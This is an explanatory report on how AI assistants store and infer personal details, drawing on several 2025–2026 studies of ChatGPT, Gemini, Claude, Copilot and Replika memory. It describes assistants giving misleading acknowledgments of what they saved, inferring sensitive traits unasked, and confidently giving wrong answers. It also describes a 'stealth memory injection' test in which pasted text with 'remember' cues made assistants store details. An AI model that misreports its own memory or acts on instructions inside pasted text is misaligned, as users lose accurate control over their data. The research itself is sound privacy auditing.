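An assistant that says "you are probably in your forties" may have read this in a saved note or inferred it on the spot from old conversations. A saved inference can affect answers on unrelated subjects for months, but the user can delete it if the settings show it. An inference made on the spot has no entry to delete, and the assistant can make it again as long as it can draw on the same conversations.

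Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, measured how much a model can infer about people from chats in which they don't describe themselves. They used ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had reported their age, gender and country in a survey. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, flagged messages in which users described themselves, such as "I am a single mom of two". The researchers kept only the histories with no flagged messages and had the same model predict each person's traits from them.

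They scored the predictions with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each group, F1 combines the share of the model's guesses of that group that were right with the share of the group's members that it found. The weighted version averages these scores, giving larger groups more weight. They compared Llama with two baselines: one that predicts the most common answer for everybody, and XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, trained on features such as word frequencies, writing style and topics.

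| Trait | Most common answer, F1 | XGBoost, F1 | Llama, F1 | Most common answer, % correct | Llama, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 40% | 52% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 66% | 76% |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 43% | 81% |

The fourth column of figures follows from the group sizes. An earlier version of the paper gave much higher scores for age (0.84) and gender (0.90).

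Country was the easiest trait to infer, often from the language, since Portuguese strongly suggests Brazil in a sample like this. On gender, Llama was right ten percentage points more often than guessing "male" every time would be. On age, it was only slightly more accurate than XGBoost.

Llama was wrong about some groups more often than others. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. When it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases. In its explanations, it often treated technical skill as a sign that someone was male, young or Western. A model's account of its own reasoning can be unreliable, but here the explanations match the errors. If an assistant saved guesses like these, a female software engineer would be more likely than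 a male one to have a false entry in her memory store.

For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also tried to predict religion and voting preference, both special-category data. The ChatGPT histories gave an F1 of 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting, while YouTube searches gave 0.83 for religion. The paper gives no baseline for religion, so the ChatGPT result may be no better than guessing the same religion for everyone. If 80% of the participants were Hindu, roughly the share in India as a whole, answering "Hindu" every time would also score 0.71.

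Llama made these predictions from people's messages, so they are not evidence of what ChatGPT has stored. But they do show that an entry-by-entry audit can miss what a model could infer, because entries that never mention gender or nationality may still give it enough information to guess both.

In an article reprinted by The Indian Express, a New York Times reporter used a personal account to ask ChatGPT and Gemini for everything they had figured out that the user "never actually stated", along with the clues. The chatbots correctly guessed the reporter's age range, partly because the reporter had not asked about late-night activities. They worked out the reporter's income level from a German car and a nanny's contract, and a long-term foot problem from occasional questions about toe pain. Gemini inferred from a flight search that the reporter lived in Oakland, and guessed that the home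 was in a nicer part of the city from a motorcycle, a car under repair and a rusty patio table.

The reporter was the only judge of the guesses, and the article is mostly about the successful ones. Some were specific enough to be impressive, but others, such as perfectionism or a tendency to be sceptical, would sound right to many people. The answers show that the chatbots could still draw on details about the car and the nanny's contract. But because the prompts told the chatbots to infer things, the answers don't show whether "high income" was already in the memory store.

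The tests by Jarin and colleagues also do not establish whether assistants store inferences. Their invented users stated their traits in conversation, so the tests measure what the assistants retain. Researchers could test for stored inferences by creating a user who mentions Friday prayers at a mosque but never names a religion, then checking the memory store for "Muslim" before asking the assistant anything that might prompt the guess.

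A stated memory can also lead to a bad inference later. The Wall Street Journal interviewed Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer, for *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, which appeared in the Hindustan Times. To keep a chatbot from including his wife in a trip, he had told it that they had separated. It later attributed his stress to the divorce when he complained about a frustrating day at work, and again when he asked for help with his schedule. The chatbot had stored a true statement from him and made the inference about his stress each time it answered.

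### The wrong person or the wrong time

People often ask an assistant about somebody else, and the assistant may treat the details as facts about the user. The Hindustan Times article describes a parent who asks about a child's ADHD symptoms and, weeks later, gets productivity advice suited to someone with attention difficulties. Google has described a similar error with photographs, in which its system infers from hundreds of pictures of a user at a golf course that he loves golf, when he was there for his son. If partners share an account and one polishes a résumé, the other may get suggestions about a job search.

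The golf example is hypothetical, and the article offers the ADHD case as a warning without naming anyone it happened to. The mistake is plausible because it takes only the same step that produced "User likes Nirvana", but there is little evidence of how common it is. In Dash and colleagues' sample, an entry about the wrong person should have scored 1 or 2, and only 9% of entries did. That 9% also includes entries from uploaded files and overstated preferences, so mistaken identity probably accounts for a small part of it, unless GPT-4o made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

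Some researchers' labelling tools assume that personal details in a conversation are about the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* told its labelling model to treat any symptom, drug or lab result as the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise, and found personal health information in 21% of conversations. Zaman and Garimella gave their model a similar rule for all kinds of personal information, and it flagged 34.5% of messages. A daughter who pastes in her mother's test results without mentioning her mother would be counted as disclosing her own health information. Both figures therefore probably overstate what users revealed about themselves, though neither paper estimates by how much.

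Memories can also record something temporary as if it were permanent. A user who was training for a marathon six months ago may have since torn a ligament but still get meal plans for a runner. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* argues that ChatGPT records passing symptoms as permanent traits. One of its examples is an entry about a user with a persistent dry cough and a low evening fever.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model had altered personal details in the published entries to protect the donors, and "persistent" may have been the user's own word. The study's counts do not clearly support the argument either. Symptoms were the main subject of 16% of the conversations containing health information, but only 4% of the memory logs containing it. ChatGPT seems to have left out many passing symptoms, although it may have recorded some as diagnoses, which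 would be counted under a different label. Finding out would require comparing entries with their original messages, and the paper does not report doing that.

The saved-memory list gave ChatGPT the date of each entry, so the model could in principle treat a cough from last winter as over. The date would not help with an entry about a runner's training if the runner was injured later, because nothing in the entry shows that the training has stopped.

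## A larger sample: 12,112 memories from 766 ChatGPT users

Garimella's analysis covers about six times as many entries as the 80-donor study, from people in very different countries. About 65% of the entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. A few contained drug regimens, a password or details of a mortgage in arrears. More than a quarter of the users had entries with identifying details about someone else.

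### The donors and the labels

The exports came from the panel described in *How People Use ChatGPT*. It has 1,252 members: 557 in India, 246 in Brazil, 243 in Nigeria and 206 in Pakistan. They joined through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks, and uploaded their files between December 2025 and February 2026. About two-thirds are men, and an earlier version of the paper shows that 89% used ChatGPT's free plan. Garimella found saved memories in the files of 766 people, who averaged about 16 each. He has not published results by country.

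He had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, label every entry on nine points. Two were the GDPR's categories, personal data and special-category data. The others were:

- information that OpenAI has singled out as especially sensitive, such as passwords and medical records
- identifying details about people other than the user
- psychological inferences
- sensitive topics such as addiction, trauma or immigration status
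- the risk that the entry alone could identify the user
- whether the user had stated the content or ChatGPT had inferred it
- the kind of task the user was doing at the time

His post gives results for only some of these. It has no totals for personal data, special-category data or psychological inferences, the main categories in the 80-donor study.

In a second pass, GPT-5 assessed the whole list of each of the 577 users with at least three entries, who averaged about 20. It estimated how much the list revealed about the person's demographics and how easily a reader could identify the person. It also looked for contradictions between entries and for signs that the user was leaving professional decisions to ChatGPT.

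Garimella calls the work "a first pass" and warns that the results "may not be fully correct" and need some manual cleaning and checking. The work took a few hours with two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and cost less than $10 in API fees. He spot-checked some entries but reports no comparison with human labels. He still considers a codebook and trained human annotators the gold standard for a finished academic study.

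### From code projects to drug lists

Typical entries recorded that someone was building a web app, learning Mandarin or wanted short replies in bullet points. Others contained ordinary identifying details.

| Detail | Entries | Share of 12,112 |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1,770 | 14.6% |
| Jobs and employers | 700 | 5.8% |
| Locations | 509 | 4.2% |
| Family details | 452 | 3.7% |

Of the 509 locations, 139 were cities and 29 were postcodes or addresses. One entry can contain several kinds of detail, so the share of entries with at least one of the four kinds could be from 14.6% to 28.3%. The names are presumably ones the panel's upload script missed.

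Garimella classed 84 entries, or 0.7%, as "highly sensitive". They belonged to 46 people, 6% of those with any entries. He describes six entries as concerning passwords, 23 as medical records and one as financial account information. If all 30 are among the 84, the other 54 concern topics such as a mental-health crisis, addiction, domestic violence, financial distress or signs that the user is a minor.

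One medical entry listed six psychiatric drugs, five of them with strengths. Three of the six are antipsychotics, so the list suggests a serious illness without naming one. Other entries recorded fertility treatments and a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder.

Such details can also make ChatGPT's answers safer. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* had a Gemini model judge health conversations from the same panel, first on their own and then alongside what the user had revealed in earlier chats. With that added context, the model judged about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe to be unsafe for that user. Someone taking six psychiatric drugs has good reason to want ChatGPT to consider them when it recommends a cold remedy, but may not want it to have the list during a conversation about a job application.

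Most of the six password entries only described how a login system worked, but two contained credentials. One was the username and password for a MySQL database, which a student had typed while getting help with homework. The other was a project token for Mixpanel, a service that tracks how people use websites and apps. Garimella writes that the token would give anyone API access to the account's analytics, though he does not report testing either credential. The practical damage may have been small, since a homework password may open only a practice database, and websites often include Mixpanel tokens in their public code to send data to the service. Storing the password to a hospital's database in the same way would be far more serious.

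The financial entry, in Portuguese, recorded missed mortgage payments, their due dates and a threat of foreclosure.

A small rate of labelling errors could greatly change the count of 84. If GPT-5 wrongly flagged one in 200 harmless entries, about 60 of the 84 would be harmless. So many errors are unlikely among the medical records, because every one Garimella spot-checked was a specific clinical disclosure, but he reports no such check for the other topics. GPT-5 may also have missed sensitive entries, which would make 84 too low.

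### Information about other people

Garimella had not expected to find so much about people other than the user. Details identifying other people appeared in 703 entries (5.8%) belonging to 205 users (27%). These entries included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, colleagues' opinions of the user, ex-partners' behaviour and doctors' recommendations. Garimella's own list includes his spouse's name and his child's age.

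The number of people described is unknown, because one child may appear in five entries and one entry may name a whole family. Some may be fictional characters, like the creative director in the 80-donor study, although GPT-5 was supposed to count only real people. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that creative writing was the largest topic among the Nigerian donors, at 10.4% of their conversations. The count may also have missed some entries about real people if the upload script removed their names.

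Much of this information probably reaches ChatGPT because people need help with problems that involve someone else. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, only 46% to 64% of health conversations were about the user's own health, across four countries. In three of them, women's health conversations were more likely than men's to be about a dependant (11% against 1% in Nigeria, 9% against 4% in Pakistan, and 6% against 1% in Brazil). In India the figure was 3% for both.

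Asking for advice about relationships or children has the same effect, because it is hard to do without describing someone. In its second pass, GPT-5 found signs of reliance on ChatGPT for relationship advice in 60 of the 577 lists and for parenting decisions in 46. It also found signs of reliance for financial advice in 78 lists, medical advice in 64, mental-health support in 46 and legal advice in 11. These counts are weak evidence of what people did, because a note that someone asked about a dose doesn't show that they took it.

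The people described in these entries have no way to see them. The settings page shows users only the memories in their own account, and the notice that ChatGPT has updated its memory appears only in that user's conversation. If a man tells ChatGPT about his colleague's drinking, the colleague gets no notice and can't see the entry, even if she uses ChatGPT herself. Only the man can delete it in the settings, and he may leave it there because he doesn't know it exists or finds it useful.

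An entry about an ex-partner's behaviour probably gives one side of a break-up, and the ex-partner can't correct it. ChatGPT may treat the entry as background fact in later conversations.

Garimella argues that the GDPR does not clearly settle how to treat people whom a user merely mentions. The regulation formally covers them, since a named colleague is an identifiable person with rights to see and erase their personal data, whoever supplied it. It also generally requires a company to inform people when it gets their data from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort.

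Those rights are hard to use. To answer a request from a woman called Maria, OpenAI would have to search other people's memory stores for Marias and work out which entries were about her. The GDPR excuses a company from most such requests if it can show that it cannot tell whom the data describe, unless the person supplies enough information to identify herself in the data. To do that, Maria would have to know whose account held the entries. Even then, giving her a copy could expose what the user had said in private, and the GDPR protects the user too. So Garimella's conclusion that these people cannot get their information deleted is too strong as a statement of European law, but close to the truth in practice. Most of his donors also live outside Europe, where the GDPR would not normally apply.

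### How harmless entries add up to identify someone

A list of memories can identify a person even if no single entry does. Garimella gives an example with three entries: the user is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP, and has a wife, Maria, who is pregnant with their second child. The table shows how quickly these details reduce the number of people the user could be. Berlin's population is approximate, and the other numbers are invented.

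| What a reader has learned | People who still fit |
|---|---|
| Lives in Berlin | 3,700,000 |
| Works at SAP | 1,000 |
| Is a senior data engineer | 20 |
| Has a wife | 10 |
| The wife's name is Maria | Probably 1 |

If one wife in 50 is called Maria, the chance that any of the other nine engineers is also married to a Maria is about 17%. The employer narrows the search most, from millions of people to a thousand. The wife's name then probably singles out one engineer, which neither the city nor the job could do, even though there are thousands of Marias in Berlin.

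Garimella thinks two LinkedIn searches would probably find this person. It may take more than that, because LinkedIn profiles don't normally name spouses, and the reader might also need a wedding photo or a public social media account. A colleague would recognize the person without searching.

A reader who identifies the engineer can link every other entry in the list to them, including any about depression or debt. The reader also learns that Maria is pregnant, which is health information about someone who may never have used ChatGPT.

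GPT-5 rated 83% of the 577 lists as medium risk for re-identification and 13 lists (2.3%) as high risk. The remaining 15%, about 85 lists, were presumably low risk. High-risk lists combined, for example, a name with an address or phone number, or a name with an employer, an occupation and a city. Seventeen users had lists that revealed eight or more demographic attributes.

These ratings are GPT-5's estimates, and nobody tested them by trying to identify the donors. The medium rating is hard to interpret because Garimella does not define it, and it covers five lists in six, so it does little to separate risky lists from safe ones. The 13 high-risk lists are better evidence because he describes the combinations behind them. The donors' actual accounts probably contained more high-risk lists than that. If the upload script removed a name from a list that also contained an address, GPT-5 might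 have rated the list medium instead of high.

OpenAI can already connect a list with an account. The risk is that someone who obtains the list without the account details, such as a researcher or someone with a leaked file, could use clues like these to identify the user. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, the panel's researchers did not publish the conversations because a combination of life events can identify someone even after names are removed. They released labels and summary tables instead.

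Donors also kept revealing personal details at a nearly steady rate as they used ChatGPT. Zaman and Garimella found that, on average, the first half of a donor's history contained 52% of the messages flagged as personal. Of those messages, 25% were about jobs or education and 11% about locations, while 1.5% explicitly stated the user's age and 0.3% their gender. These figures describe messages, not saved memories, but they suggest that a list of memories can become more identifying over time without the user setting out to describe themselves.

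### Why the two studies' rates differ

Dash and colleagues found a request behind 4.1% of entries, while Garimella found signs of one for 0.6%. The gap for sensitive content looks even larger, at 7% versus 0.7%. These gaps don't show that ChatGPT treated the two groups of users differently.

The 7% and Garimella's "highly sensitive" share measure different things. An entry about a user's rheumatoid arthritis is special-category data, so it counts towards the 7%, but it might not be detailed enough to count as a medical record in Garimella's group. An ordinary statement of religion or sexual orientation also counts towards the 7%, but he lists neither among his group's topics. His group also includes passwords and foreclosure threats, which are not special-category data. The right comparison for the 7% would be his count of special-category entries, which GPT-5 produced but he has not published.

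Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching the user's message for English trigger words. Garimella does not explain how he identified them, and none of the nine labels he describes covers who started an entry. If GPT-5 looked for a request in the entry itself, it would have missed most of them, because "User is vegetarian" reads the same whether or not the user asked ChatGPT to remember it. If his method missed six out of every seven requests, the true share of entries that users requested would be about 4%, much the same as in the smaller study, and ChatGPT would still have started about 96%.

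The labelling models may also account for some of the difference. GPT-4o and GPT-5 could label the same entry differently, and only Dash and colleagues compared their model's labels with human ones. Running both models on the same entries, with the same definitions, would show how much the choice of model affects the labels.

Dash and colleagues also required their 80 donors to have at least 100 conversations, while half the members of the larger panel had 60 or fewer. The panel had about 6.0 entries per 100 conversations (12,112 from 202,590), and the donors had about 5.5 (2,050 from an estimated 37,000). These rates are similar, so the longer lists in the smaller study seem mostly to reflect heavier use. The comparison is approximate because one study counted unique memories and the other counted every update.

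The two collections cover nearly the same months, so timing probably explains little of the difference between them. The mix of models could still differ. In the larger panel, over 95% of conversations used GPT-4o until mid-2025, when the GPT-5 models began to replace it. Garimella doesn't break the entries down by date either.

| Measure | Dash and colleagues | Garimella | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
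| Donors with any entries | 81% | 61% | Yes, allowing for heavier use in the smaller study |
| Entries per 100 conversations | About 5.5 | About 6.0 | Roughly |
| Entries containing a name | About 11.5% | 14.6% | Roughly |
| Entries with a detected request | 4.1% | 0.6% | Only as evidence that requests are rare |
| Sensitive entries | 7% | 0.7% | No |
| Users with a sensitive entry | 54% | 6% | No |

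The studies' figures for names cover the most similar content, though the upload script probably lowered the larger study's figure. The shares of users with a sensitive entry are the least comparable, because the studies define "sensitive" differently and their memory lists differ in length.

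## Five assistants tested with invented users

Jarin and colleagues invented two users and gave their personal details to five assistants in ordinary conversation, without asking the assistants to remember them. ChatGPT kept four-fifths of the details, Replika kept about three-fifths, and Copilot, Gemini and Claude each kept between 31% and 40%. Because the users were invented, the researchers knew everything each had disclosed and could tell all five assistants the same things, which is impossible with donated files. The percentages are generous, though, because an attribute apparently counted as stored if it appeared even once.

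### Two personas with 83 attributes

The researchers started with nine assistants. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped long-term memory during the study, Grok's bot detection blocked the testing software, and Mistral's free plan allowed only about 25 messages a day. That left ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, all on free accounts with the default model. The tests ran for about 400 hours in June and July 2026.

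Each persona had a value for 83 attributes in 11 categories: identifiers (such as passport and credit card numbers), demographics, health, family, finances, location, personal history, life events, distressing events (such as bankruptcy or domestic violence), preferences, and harmful behaviour (such as drug use or self-harm). The study gives no overall rate for special-category data because its categories do not match the GDPR's. For example, it puts religion and political orientation under demographics, and union membership under personal history.

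To get rare values, the researchers told the model that generated them to avoid common names and typical combinations. It might give a young adult a rare chronic illness, for instance. They rejected numbers with repeated or sequential digits. They also used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to measure each value's perplexity, which is higher when the text is less likely under the model. Names and illnesses had to score well against common alternatives, and each identifier came from the higher-scoring of 100 random candidates.

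OpenAI's o3-mini then wrote about 13 conversations for each persona, usually one per category, playing both the user and the assistant. Each conversation had 10 to 14 turns and an everyday purpose, such as preparing a visa application or getting relationship advice, and the personal details came up along the way. The researchers added typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences to some of the user's messages. Software then typed the user's messages into each assistant's website. None of the messages asked the assistant to remember anything, so whatever it kept was system-initiated.

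### What counted as stored

After the conversations, the researchers deleted the chat history but left the assistant's saved memory in place. They then inspected each account and questioned its assistant. An attribute counted as stored if it appeared in the settings or if the assistant gave its value when asked what it remembered in general or when asked about that attribute. Wrong values did not count, nor did replies in which the assistant admitted to remembering something without disclosing it.

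OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the replies with the true values. It agreed with human labels on 99% of 500 replies.

It is doubtful that deleting Gemini's chats left only its saved memory to test. In another setting, the researchers were meant to delete saved memory as well as chats, but Gemini's option for deleting memories was unavailable, so they could only delete its activity history again. The steps for Gemini were therefore the same in both settings, yet it answered 10.3% of the attribute questions correctly in the first and none in the second.

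Timing is the most likely explanation. The researchers waited 48 hours before testing full deletion but mention no such wait for the other setting, so some of the attributes they counted as stored by Gemini may have come from chats that Google had not finished deleting.

ChatGPT's result may have a similar problem. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to reach ChatGPT's memory, so some of its answers may have come from a background profile based on the deleted chats. ChatGPT could still repeat the details to a user who had just deleted those chats, but the result does not show that it had stored them as saved memories.

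The rule can also miss stored details, because assistants sometimes don't reveal them when asked, as with Copilot and the birth date. Jarin and colleagues also tried less direct prompts, such as asking for help with a task that required the detail or demanding an answer within 60 seconds. These prompts brought out some attributes that the direct questions had not, including self-harm. The researchers left those answers out of the storage totals.

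### Storage after ordinary conversation

| Assistant | Attributes stored, of 83 | Share stored | Attribute questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 80.7% | 35.0% |
| Replika | 49 | 59.0% | About 26% |
| Copilot | 33 | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Gemini | 28 | 33.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude | 26 | 31.3% | 10.1% |

Replika's figures are calculated from the averages that Jarin and colleagues report for all five assistants.

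ChatGPT answered only 35% of the questions correctly, yet the researchers counted 81% of the attributes as stored. The settings page and the general question explain part of the difference, since together they added eight attributes. Most of it comes from the counting method. The two personas had 166 values between them, but every published share is a whole number out of 83, so the researchers seem to have counted an attribute as stored if it turned up for either persona. They also ran each test three times, which gave most attributes several chances to be counted.

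Suppose an assistant keeps one persona's religion and the other's blood type. It has kept two of the four facts, but under this rule it has stored both attributes, or 100%.

ChatGPT may therefore have kept anywhere from 40% to 81% of the average persona's details, and Claude from 16% to 31%. ChatGPT leads Copilot, Gemini and Claude whichever counting rule is used, because even its lowest possible average is slightly above Copilot's highest. The size of its lead varies with the rule. ChatGPT stored twice as many attributes as Copilot but gave only 1.4 times as many correct answers.

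Copilot was also more consistent than ChatGPT. About 71% of its answers were correct for the attributes it disclosed at least once in answer to a specific question, compared with about 49% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have had many of these attributes for only one persona, or it may have had them for both but not always disclosed them.

ChatGPT stored every attribute about finances, personal history, life events, distressing events, preferences and harmful behaviour. It also stored 91% of the health attributes, 86% of the family attributes and 75% of the location attributes. These percentages imply that only three of the 16 attributes it missed were about health, family or location. The other 13 must have been identifiers or demographic details.

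ChatGPT was therefore more likely to keep an account of someone's drug use than their passport number. A filter that looks for identifiers would produce this pattern, but it would do little to help a user who mainly worries that ChatGPT will remember an eating disorder.

Claude stored the least and kept no identifiers, but it stored all the financial attributes, such as income, net worth and credit score. There seem to have been eight of these, nearly a third of everything it kept. Gemini stored none of the distressing events. Jarin and colleagues found the most sensitive attributes mainly in ChatGPT and Replika. Replika is a companion app, so its users may expect it to remember a bereavement or a bad week, but it is harder to assume that someone who asked ChatGPT for help with an email expects the same.

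The categories are small, so one attribute can change a percentage a lot. The 91% for health is ten of eleven attributes, and the 75% for location is three of four.

The number of attributes also differs from the number of notes, because one note can cover several attributes. For example, an assistant that has saved a home address can answer questions about the user's ZIP code, state and country. A note that a user's parents cut contact after he came out as gay would cover both his sexual orientation and the family separation.

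### Pasted text that contains the word "remember"

People often paste emails and documents into an assistant, and the pasted text may include instructions that aren't meant for the assistant. In an invented example, a clinic writes, "Please remember that your surgery is on 14 March," and the patient pastes the email and asks for a polite reply. The assistant may treat the clinic's reminder as a request to store the surgery date.

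Jarin and colleagues tested this in their second condition, which they call "stealth memory injection". The pasted text held only the persona's own details and cues such as "remember", although the name suggests an attack. In the next message, the user asked for help with the text, such as a summary or rewrite. These conversations were shorter, at four or five turns. The last column below shows how often the assistant acknowledged at the time that it had saved a detail.

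| Assistant | Stored after ordinary conversation | Stored after pasted text | Change in percentage points | Said it had saved the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 39.8% | 65.1% | +25.3 | 75.6% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 47.0% | +15.7 | 21.2% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 44.6% | +10.8 | 82.3% |
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 84.3% | +3.6 | 74.4% |
| Replika | 59.0% | 47.0% | −12.0 | 31.0% |

The largest changes by category were in Claude and Gemini. Claude went from storing no identifiers to storing half of them, including email addresses, phone numbers and legal names. Gemini went from storing none of the distressing events to storing all of them. Copilot added health and financial details, including surgery dates.

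ChatGPT stored only three more attributes after the pasted text than after ordinary conversation, a rise too small to mean much. The researchers name four that it newly stored: gender, sex, sexual preferences and political orientation. It must therefore have left out at least one attribute that it had stored after ordinary conversation. Copilot gained 21 attributes and Claude 13, increases that are much harder to put down to chance, even with only two personas.

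Gemini's replies did not reliably show what it had saved. It said it had saved a detail 82% of the time, but the researchers could later find fewer than half the attributes, even counting those that turned up only once. Gemini may have relied on the chats themselves, which the researchers then deleted. A user can't tell from a reply like "I'll remember that" whether Gemini has saved the detail or is relying on the chat.

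Claude showed the opposite mismatch, acknowledging that it saved only 3% of the health details and 21% of all details, though 47% of the attributes counted as stored. Part of that gap arises because the acknowledgment figures are shares of attempts, while the storage figure is the share of attributes found at least once.

It is less clear that the word "remember" caused the increases. The pasted text also packed many details into one block, looked like a document and came with a different kind of request. A fair test would compare the same pasted text with and without the word, but the study had no version without it.

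A preliminary test on 12 mostly sensitive attributes suggests that the cue was not the whole cause. In that test, the researchers also added "remember that" to ordinary messages, making them explicit requests to save each detail. Most of the assistants still stored more from pasted text. If the cue alone mattered, the explicit requests should have led to at least as much storage. The researchers chose this form of pasted text for the main study partly because it led to the most storage, so the main study's results are closer to a bad case than a typical one.

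Replika's fall of 12 points also doesn't fit the simple explanation that the cue makes assistants save more. Replika had stored all 12 attributes in every version of the preliminary test.

Pasted text also makes it harder to tell who started an entry. The trigger-word search that Dash and colleagues used would match "remember" in the clinic's email and count the resulting entry as the patient's request. Some of the 84 requests they found among ChatGPT's entries could have come from pasted text, in which case genuine requests would be even rarer.

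### Could the assistants have guessed?

Jarin and colleagues do not describe the obvious control, which is to ask the same questions on an account that was never given the facts and count how many answers happen to be right.

Rare values make up for this when the possibilities are nearly endless, as with passport numbers, which no assistant will guess. But when an attribute has only a few possible values, the researchers can't rule out lucky guesses by choosing carefully. An assistant that picked one of the eight common blood types at random for each of six questions, three per persona, would have a 55% chance of being right at least once. For a trait with two possible values, the chance would be 98%.

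Real assistants do not guess at random, and these could easily avoid guessing because the question asked whether they remembered the attribute and requested the exact value only if they did. Unusual values also make a correct guess less likely. One persona had B-negative blood, so an assistant that guessed the most common type would have been wrong.

Still, a good memory doesn't stop a system from guessing. *Ground Truth First* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, examined their errors. The most accurate system gave a specific wrong answer in 93.9% of its errors, compared with 62.7% for the least accurate, and hardly ever answered that it didn't know. These results come from a benchmark, not from tests of the five assistants, but they are a reason to want the missing control.

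The accounts with everything deleted are the closest substitute for a test of guessing. After ordinary conversation and full deletion, Gemini answered none of the attribute questions correctly, and Claude answered 0.6% correctly. If both guess as readily with an empty memory as with a full one, guessing explains almost none of their storage totals. The result also suggests that GPT-4.1 rarely marked a wrong answer correct.

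ChatGPT and Copilot are harder to judge because they still answered 26.7% and 23.8% of the questions correctly after full deletion. It is implausible that all of ChatGPT's correct answers after deletion were guesses, since they included ulcerative colitis and the approval of an H-1B work visa. But some of the vaguer answers may have been guesses, and the study can't separate them from data that survived deletion. If all of them were guesses, memory would account for only about eight of the 35 percentage points ChatGPT scored before deletion.

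An assistant can also infer one attribute from another. If it has saved that someone holds an F-1 visa, it can say that the person is a foreign student in the United States without having stored their citizenship or education. The study would count such an answer as stored, although there would be no entry to delete, as with other traits inferred on the spot.

### ChatGPT's memory changed during the tests

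OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's saved-memory list on 4 June 2026, just as the tests were starting. Paying users in the United States got the new system first. OpenAI promised it to free accounts over the following weeks (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026), and the rollout across plans and countries was still under way on 12 June. The test accounts could have had the old system, the new one, or each in turn.

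Jarin and colleagues don't say which system their accounts had, but it was probably the older one when they cleared ChatGPT's memory. They used a "delete all" option under saved memories, which belongs to the older list. The newer system has a memory summary with an option to delete its contents and turn memory off. The 80.7% therefore probably describes a design that OpenAI was already phasing out.

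The models also changed. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's most-used model, on 24 June. On 6 July it replaced the smaller model that takes over when a user reaches the usage limit. A free account running hundreds of test conversations would probably have reached that limit often. If the ordinary conversations came before one of these changes and the pasted text came after it, the change in model could explain part of any difference between their results.

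Jarin and colleagues tested no paid accounts, and paying users might get different results. OpenAI's June update, for example, doubled the memory capacity of Plus and Pro accounts.

### How far an invented user resembles a real one

Researchers who study personalised websites often use "sock puppets", accounts that the researchers control. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) explains why. Volunteers may not include the kinds of user the researchers need. They also bring habits and histories that the researchers can't fully observe, so it is hard to tell which results come from the system and which from the person.

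Invented users also let researchers test disclosures they could hardly ask a volunteer to make, such as suicidal thoughts or a criminal record. Jarin had used the approach on a smaller scale in *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), a paper on what happens to chatbot data after a user dies. The researchers gave six ChatGPT and Replika accounts an invented name, age, country, hobbies and credit card number. A day later, they posed as the account holder's friend and asked for the person's age and card number.

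*MemAudit* (2026), which also tests memory with synthetic users, warns that its results may not extend to people who write in several languages, come from other cultures, guard their privacy closely or change quickly. Most of these gaps also apply to Jarin and colleagues' personas, whose attributes include Social Security numbers and American visas. Somebody who guards their privacy would not mention 83 personal details in 13 conversations.

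That is more than six details per conversation. In the two donation studies, ChatGPT saved about six entries per hundred conversations. Those users were often asking about code or homework and had disclosed nothing worth saving, so the two rates are compatible. The 80.7% is closer to what ChatGPT might keep from someone who tells it a lot about their life.

A language model also writes differently from a person. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared model-simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online shopping tasks. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the shopping assistant's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. The study did not involve memory, but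 whether an assistant saves something may also depend on how the user phrases it.

The invented users in the memory study may have been less lifelike than those customers, because o3-mini had written both sides of each conversation in advance. If the real assistant asked a follow-up question, the next scripted message would presumably not have answered it. Real users answer such questions and may reveal details they had not planned to give.

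The personas' rare values could themselves affect what an assistant saves. An assistant that prioritizes distinctive details may be more likely to keep an unusual illness than hay fever, so the personas would overstate how much it keeps about most people. It may instead be more cautious about saving unusual medical details, and the personas would then understate how much it keeps. Researchers could test this by giving the same assistant a third persona with a common name, an ordinary job and hay fever.

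## What the memory page leaves out and what survives deletion

In May 2025, Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, and the software developer Simon Willison each published a profile of himself that ChatGPT had compiled from his old conversations. ChatGPT's settings did not show these profiles. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) gives a prompt that let paying users see their own by asking ChatGPT to copy out everything under four named headings. OpenAI had introduced the profile in April and extended it to free accounts in June.

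### The profile in the system prompt

| Heading | What it contained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant Response Preferences | How the user likes ChatGPT to answer | Willison often asks for recalculations or other sources to check a fact |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | Long summaries of recurring subjects | He had calculated the carbon footprint of AI use, orchestras and electric vehicles |
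| Helpful User Insights | Facts about the person | He lives in Half Moon Bay, California, and is especially fond of pelicans |
| Recent Conversation Content | The user's own messages from about 40 chats | Rehberger had asked about the weather in Seattle, then Portland |
| User Interaction Metadata | Usage data | Willison's account was 237 weeks old |

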